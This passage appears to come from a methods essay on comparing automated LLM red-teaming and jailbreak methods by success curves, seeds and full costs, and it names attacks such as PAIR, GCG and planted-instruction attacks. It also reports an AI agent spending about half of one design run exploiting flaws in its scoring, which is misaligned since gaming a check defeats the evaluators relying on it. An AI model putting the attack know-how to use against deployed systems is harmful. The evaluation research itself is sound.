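Timing was more informative when the researchers compared languages. They used a Cox model to estimate the hazard, the chance that the next strategy works given that all earlier ones have failed. The model compared languages within the same harmful task, so differences in task difficulty did not distort the result. On Qwen3-Next, the hazard in Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74 times the hazard in English (95% interval), although the final ASRs were only five points apart, at 80% and 85%. On Gemini 3 Flash, the hazard in Urdu was 1.18 to 2.08 times the hazard in English. Five of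 the 18 intervals excluded equality with English, whereas chance alone would produce about one.

A strategy can take one target call or many, so the curves don't show how many calls an attacker needs. The confidence intervals for the curves treat the 176 prompts as independent, but four versions of one task probably tend to succeed or fail together, which would make the intervals too narrow. The Cox model assumes that the ratio between two languages is the same at every strategy, so it has the same weakness as the log-rank test when curves cross.

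Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners*, used a capped mean instead. They tested systems that combine a neural network with explicit rules, such as one that reads the digits in a Sudoku and then solves it. Each search tried 256 altered inputs and continued after finding a failure. If a search found no failures, they recorded its full running time as the time to first failure and 256 as the number of inputs, to avoid the optimistic bias of averaging only successful searches. The table compares two other methods with RCW, one of their own, whose value is 1 in every column.

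| Method | Running time | Capped time to first failure | Capped inputs to first failure | Failures found per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.71 | 0.74 | 1.08 | 0.20 |
| TensorFuzz | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.06 | 0.45 |

Random search appears to reach its first failure sooner than RCW, although it needs more inputs to do so. The cap of 256 inputs may explain part of this. Random search reaches the cap in 71% of the time RCW takes, so when neither method finds a failure, random search gets the shorter recorded time. A common time limit would remove this advantage, because random search would use the remaining time to try more inputs.

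The capped number of inputs hardly separates the ten methods that Wen and colleagues timed. It ranges only from 1.00 to 1.09, while the number of failures per second varies almost sixfold. The narrow range could arise because most searches found a first failure quickly or because most reached the cap. Reporting the share of capped searches beside the average would show which.

### Seeds and the number of runs

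Bhatt and colleagues show how much results can depend on the random seed. They ran two versions of their search for planted-instruction attacks with five seeds each and counted the findings, including false alarms. Individual runs produced between 0 and 16 findings. One version averaged 1.8, with a standard deviation of 1.3, and the other averaged 4.6, with a standard deviation of 6.0. The researchers loosely call this an eightfold spread, though the highest count was about 3.5 times the average for that version. Their main point is still sound. The difference between the averages is 2.8, with a standard error of about 2.7, so the experiment can't show which version is better.

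They also observed that the averages seemed to settle after three or four seeds, but warned that they had tried only one ordering of the seeds. Four seeds would be too few to compare these versions. With a standard deviation of 6.0, the average of four runs has a standard error of 3, which is larger than the difference between the versions. An evaluator would need about 40 seeds per version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8.

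A single seed can also exaggerate an effect. When Bhatt and colleagues added bonus rewards to the second version, the number of findings fell from 16 to 1, which they describe as a 94% collapse. But they tested only one seed, the one that had given the version without bonuses its best result. That version averaged 4.6 findings, so a single run with one finding is unremarkable.

Red-teaming evaluators also have to divide their runs between goals. Suppose they test m randomly chosen goals with r runs each and want to estimate the average success rate over all goals of that kind. The variance of the estimate is

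V_between / m + V_within / (mr),

where V_between measures how much the success rate varies from goal to goal and V_within measures the average variation between runs on the same goal. If half of all goals have a 90% success rate and the other half 10%, these are 0.16 and 0.09. With 100 runs in total, ten runs on each of ten goals give a standard error of 13 percentage points, whereas one run on each of 100 goals gives 5. More goals are therefore better for estimating an average. Repeated runs on a single goal are still necessary to find out how much a method depends on luck.

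When two methods are tested on the same goals, the evaluator can also use McNemar's test, which is more sensitive than Fisher's test because Fisher's treats the two sets of results as unrelated. If one method reaches 60 of 100 goals and the other reaches 70, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.18. Suppose the second method reached 15 goals that the first missed, and the first reached 5 that the second missed. McNemar's test uses only those 20 goals and gives a p-value of 0.04, which is the probability that 20 fair coin flips would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 5.

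### Easy and hard goals

Pooling the times from different goals can make a better method look worse. For example, one method might reach an easy goal in 50 seconds and never reach a hard one, while another takes 40 seconds on the easy goal and 400 on the hard one. The second method is better on both goals, but its mean time over successful runs is 220 seconds, against 50 for the first.

Differences in raw time also give hard goals too much weight. In an example from Arcuri and Briand, algorithm X needs 100 tests on the first program and 100,000 on the second, while algorithm Y needs 1 and 200,000. Y is 100 times as fast on the first program and X is only twice as fast on the second, but the raw difference is about a thousand times larger on the second. Calculating Â for each goal and then averaging avoids this problem.

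Pooling also changes the shape of a success curve, as *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* found for jailbreaking requests. Biroli adds that the far end of a pooled curve may depend on a single request, because once attacks on the easier requests have almost certainly succeeded, the hardest one accounts for nearly all the remaining chance of failure. For one small model and 400 requests, he estimates that this happens after roughly 100 attempts, so extending the curve further mostly means predicting the result for one request.

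Leaving out requests for which no attempt succeeded makes a target look easier to break than it is. Biroli kept these requests in his analysis as censored observations. When he instead averaged separate estimates for each request, he had to drop those with fewer than three successes. For one Llama model, this raised the typical chance of success per attempt, as estimated by his statistical model, from about 6% to 13%.

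The evaluator can also stratify the log-rank test by goal. This means calculating the expected and actual successes separately for each goal and then adding up the differences, so that a run on an easy goal is never compared with a run on a hard one. A goal that neither method reached adds nothing to this test, but the denominator of the ASR should still include it.

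## Costs that the time limit does not count

A 600-second limit covers only the run itself. A team may have spent hours training an attacker or weeks choosing its settings before the run, and someone may still have to check the results afterwards. Leaving out this time favours whichever method does most of its work outside the run.

Some of these costs occur only once, however many goals a team tests, while others recur with every goal or every hit.

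| Cost | When it arises | Who gains if a comparison omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Training an attacker | Once, or once per target | Trained attackers |
| Tuning settings | Once, or once per target | The method that its developers tuned most, usually the new one |
| Building a library of earlier successes | Once, with later additions | Methods that start from the library |
| Developing the method | Once | The newest method |
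| Installing and adapting the code | Once per method | Complicated methods |
| Checking hits | Every hit | Methods that produce many false hits |

### When training pays for itself

Suppose one method has a fixed cost F and then costs c per goal, while a rival has no fixed cost but costs d per goal. For N goals the totals are F + cN and dN, which are equal when

N = F / (d − c).

In the invented example, the trained attacker needs 14,400 seconds of training and then an average of 20 seconds per goal, while sampling needs 200 seconds per goal. The trained attacker saves 180 seconds per goal, so it makes up its training time after 14,400/180 = 80 goals. Including training, it would take 14,800 seconds for 20 goals, compared with 4,000 for sampling. For 159 goals, it would take 17,580 seconds, compared with 31,800. Rewriting takes 333 seconds per goal, so the trained attacker is faster overall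 than rewriting after about 46 goals.

These averages assume no time limit. With a limit of 600 seconds, sampling stops without success on some goals and averages 190 seconds, which moves the break-even point to 85 goals.

N is the number of goals the eventual user will test, which may be much smaller than the number of runs in the experiment. For example, an evaluator who makes ten runs on each of 50 goals uses the attacker 500 times, but a developer who tests each goal once uses it only 50 times, which is too few to recover the training time.

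With several targets, the break-even point depends on whether the team can reuse the attacker. If the team has to retrain it for every target, it needs 80 goals per target to break even. If one attacker works equally well on all targets, 80 goals in total are enough, such as eight on each of ten targets. The table shows the total time for ten targets with 50 goals each.

| Method | Total seconds |
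|---|---|
| Sampling | 100,000 |
| Attacker retrained for every target | 154,000 |
| Attacker trained once, equally good on every target | 24,400 |
| Attacker trained once, with its success rate per call falling from 10% to 2% on the nine new targets | 60,400 |

The shared attacker still beats sampling in the last row, even though its success rate has fallen sharply. If the rate fell to 1%, the total would be 105,400 seconds, and training the attacker would have taken more time than it saved.

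Such a drop is plausible, since Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent Against Agent* that attackers trained by reinforcement learning often do poorly against targets they have not trained on. Evaluators can measure the drop directly with an experiment like the one in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), which tests a trained attacker on goals that were not in its training and on a second target model. The GPT-Red attacker of Wallace and colleagues trained against many defenders, which should help it against new ones but made training far more expensive.

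GPT-Red still uses compute for each goal after training. It can try out attacks on the target before it submits a final one, so counting only submitted attacks would leave out most of its target calls.

### A trained attacker with published costs

In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker to plant instructions in material that a defended model would read. Training took 15,000 target calls, using 100 examples from a single question-answering task. The attacker then made ten attempts on each of 1,700 test cases, which took another 17,000 calls. Training and testing together averaged 18.8 calls per test case, compared with 43.8 to 114.2 for search methods that needed no training.

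By the formula above, the trained attacker's calls per case, including training, fall to the level of the most call-intensive of these methods after 144 cases and the least call-intensive after 444. With only 100 cases, it would have used 160 calls per case, more than any of them. Its number of calls per case therefore looks low partly because the test set is large.

Counting target calls also leaves out the computation used to update the attacker, and the break-even point can depend on whether the team measures money or time. Suppose training the invented attacker takes 15,000 calls at one cent each, plus eight graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run large models) for four hours at $2 an hour each, for a total of $214. Each goal then costs 10 cents, against $1 for sampling, so the team needs 238 goals to recover the training cost but only 80 to recover the training time.

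### Libraries and tuned settings

A method can also learn without changing its attacker model. The system built by Wang and colleagues writes successful strategies into a library and consults it when it faces a new target. They built the library by running the system on eight pairings of a test set with a target model. This cost about $20 out of pocket, excluding usage covered by a subscription. The attacker model alone accounted for about $115 of that usage. Spread over the 51 test cases they set aside for new targets, the library cost 39 cents per case out of pocket, or at least $2.65 with the attacker model included.

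The system also passes lessons from one test case to the next, so the work a case requires depends on its place in the order. Evaluators should start every repetition from the same saved library and shuffle the cases. Otherwise, later cases will look easier than they are.

Tuning is harder to see because it leaves behind only a few numbers in a settings file. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) measured how tuning affects older attacks, which alter images slightly to fool a classifier. They ran four standard attacks on nine defended models, first with default settings and then with settings chosen by an automatic search. Tuning lowered the models' accuracy under attack by 5.5 percentage points on average, and one model's accuracy fell from 35.0% to 17.3%.

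The time limit does not count time spent on tuning, so a new method can beat an old one simply because its developers tuned it and left the old one at its defaults. The remedy is to give every method the same number of tuning trials, on goals outside the comparison, and to report that number.

### The cost of discovering a method

Yao and colleagues wanted to find a new combination of attacks for each defence, a job that experts had done by hand. They budgeted separately for finding the combination and for using it. Each candidate attack could run for at most T seconds on each image. The search started with 64 candidates and 100 images, then repeatedly kept the best quarter of the candidates and doubled the number of images. It did this three times to build a sequence of three attacks.

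In the worst case, finding the sequence takes 38,400T seconds and running it on 10,000 images takes 30,000T. With T at half a second, that is 5.3 hours and 4.2 hours. The search limit is only about 1.3 times the running limit because there are so many images. With 1,000 images, it would be nearly 13 times. Starting the search with 50 images halved the search time and raised average accuracy under attack on eight models only from 9.96% to 10.12%, so the shorter search found attacks that were almost as strong.

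In 2026 AI agents began to design search methods. *Claudini* (2026) gave each candidate method a fixed computing budget but did not limit how many tokens an agent could use to devise it. One run of 100 experiments used five GPUs and 260 million tokens. At an average of 19 minutes per experiment, the run lasted about 32 hours, or roughly 160 GPU-hours if all five GPUs were busy throughout. The agents ran on ordinary subscriptions costing $20 to $200, so the tokens had no separate price.

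The time limit also leaves out earlier human work. The agents started with a library of more than 30 published methods and did much worse when they had only one. Dead ends are left out too. In one run of 189 versions, the agent spent roughly the second half exploiting flaws in the scoring. *Claudini* recommends that anyone proposing a new method either compare it with rivals that had the same kind of tuning or tune their own method equally hard.

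*AgenticRed* (2026) estimates the cost of a similar process. One run of ten generations took five days on three GPUs, at an estimated cost of $500 to $1,000 in 2025 cloud prices. Only about $10 of this went to the model that proposed the designs. If such a run produced a method as good as the hypothetical trained attacker, which saves 90 cents per goal over sampling, the savings would cover the cost of the run after roughly 560 to 1,110 goals.

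Whether to include the work of discovering a method depends on who is asking. A developer who downloads a published method does none of that work and can reasonably ignore it. Someone measuring the effort needed to break a new defence should include it if existing methods fail and an attacker would have to find another. The methods in *Claudini* also worked on models that were not used to design them, so the discovery effort could be divided across several tests.

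### Keeping each method's own budget

Published comparisons handle unequal costs in different ways. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published methods into working code, then ran them on ten targets with one judge. They kept each method's published settings instead of imposing a common budget. They wanted to reproduce the methods faithfully, and a single limit on calls or tokens might have forced some to work in ways their designers never intended.

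A plot of each method's attack success rate against the average number of tokens it used per test request shows that the rewriting method PAIR and another method, GTA, had high success rates but used far more tokens than most. ReNeLLM, EquaCode and AIR achieved competitive rates with far fewer tokens.

The plot identifies methods that get good results on a small budget, but it has only one point per method. It can't show how PAIR would have done with ReNeLLM's budget, or whether ReNeLLM would have improved with PAIR's. Success curves would show both, and researchers can still let each method use its own settings when they draw them.

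*Jailbreak Foundry* also gives rare figures for the time and tokens needed to install a method. The agents took an average of 28.2 minutes per method, ranging from 3 to 96. At that rate, preparing all 30 methods would take about 14 hours. In a sample of 12 methods, the agents used 3.86 million tokens per method, mostly cached text that the system had already processed.

Reimplementing a method too hastily can change the results. When agents implemented five methods from the papers alone, the average attack success rate was 66.5%. It rose to 86.3% when they also read the original code. An evaluator who hurriedly reimplements a rival method could therefore make it look about 20 percentage points worse than it is.

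### Three methods with 500 iterations each

In *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs*, Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers (2026) gave AttnGCG, GPTFuzzer and PAPILLON 500 iterations each and recorded what each one used. The target was Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, with 18 goals. AttnGCG is a variant of GCG. GPTFuzzer alters a set of 25 templates written by people, while PAPILLON starts with none and develops inputs for each goal separately. The last two rows are calculated from the published totals.

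| Measure | AttnGCG | GPTFuzzer | PAPILLON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals reached, out of 18 | 1 | 15 | 4 |
| Total time | 6 h 26 min | 3 h 9 min | 5 h 47 min |
| Target calls | not reported | 9,000 | 6,600 |
| Tokens used by outside models | none | 988,160 | 3,788,181 |
| Payments for outside models | none | $0.47 | $2.70 |
| Time per success | 386 min | 13 min | 87 min |
| Payments per success | none | $0.03 | $0.68 |

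PAPILLON cost about six times as much as GPTFuzzer in total, but more than 20 times as much per success, because 14 of its 18 searches failed. PAPILLON made fewer target calls because it stopped at its first success on each goal, whereas GPTFuzzer continued to the end.

Even with an equal number of iterations, the methods did different amounts of work. GPTFuzzer wrote one template per iteration and tried it on all 18 goals, while PAPILLON wrote a new input for one goal at a time. The final scoring was also uneven, because the outside judge could consider every response that GPTFuzzer's own judge had accepted, but only one response per goal from each of the other methods. The success rates are rough because there were only 18 goals and no human checked the judge.

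The payments do not include the cost of the computer that ran the target. This matters most for AttnGCG, which appears to be free without it. If a suitable GPU cost $2 an hour, the totals would be about $12.90 for AttnGCG, $6.80 for GPTFuzzer and $14.30 for PAPILLON. GPTFuzzer would still be the cheapest, but its advantage over PAPILLON in cost per success would shrink from a factor of more than 20 to about eight.

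The payments also don't include the work of writing GPTFuzzer's 25 templates. The researchers suggest that these templates may explain much of GPTFuzzer's success, and that PAPILLON might catch up if it started with them too.

### A cost sheet

A short cost sheet for each method would make such comparisons easier to judge. Its central figure is the cost per confirmed failure,

(share of fixed costs + cost of all runs + cost of checking hits) / number of confirmed failures.

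The cost of all runs must include the failed ones. The next table shows the completed sheet for two of the invented methods, with 100 goals on one target and one run of up to 600 seconds per goal. It uses the invented prices from the training example and assumes that every hit is genuine and costs nothing to check.

| Entry | Sampling | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | none | 14,400 s; $214 |
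| Average cost per goal, including failed runs | 190 s; $0.95 | 20 s; $0.10 |
| Confirmed failures | 95 | 100 |
| Cost per confirmed failure, without the fixed cost | 200 s; $1.00 | 20 s; $0.10 |
| Cost per confirmed failure, with the fixed cost | 200 s; $1.00 | 164 s; $2.24 |

The trained attacker is ten times better than sampling in both time and money before the fixed cost is added, but including that cost leaves it only slightly faster and more than twice as expensive. The sheet should also list the hardware, model versions, and prices with their dates. If a fixed cost covers several targets, the sheet should show the full amount and how the researchers divided it.

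Researchers may object that complete accounting is impractical. Few people record how long they spent on ideas that failed, and nobody can say how much of a field's earlier work a new method has inherited. A minimum version avoids most of this difficulty:

1. List everything the method needed before its first run, such as training, tuning trials or a library, and write "not recorded" where the amount is unknown.
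2. Give the total time, target calls and tokens for all runs, including failed ones.
3. Give the number of confirmed failures.
4. State the hardware, the model versions and the date.

Ordinary logs contain the second item and most of the fourth. When a method's fixed overhead is unknown, the evaluator can calculate how much would change the ranking. In the example above, the trained attacker saves 180 seconds on each of 100 failures, so it stays ahead on time if its training took less than 18,000 seconds, or five hours. Readers can often judge whether the overhead is above or below the threshold without knowing the exact amount.

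In the three-method comparison, GPTFuzzer's 15 successes cost $0.47 in payments for outside models, but would have cost about $10.10 at PAPILLON's rate. GPTFuzzer therefore remains cheaper per success on this test only if its 25 templates cost less than about $9.70, or 39 cents each. That is a reasonable assumption only for a team that can download the templates instead of writing its own.
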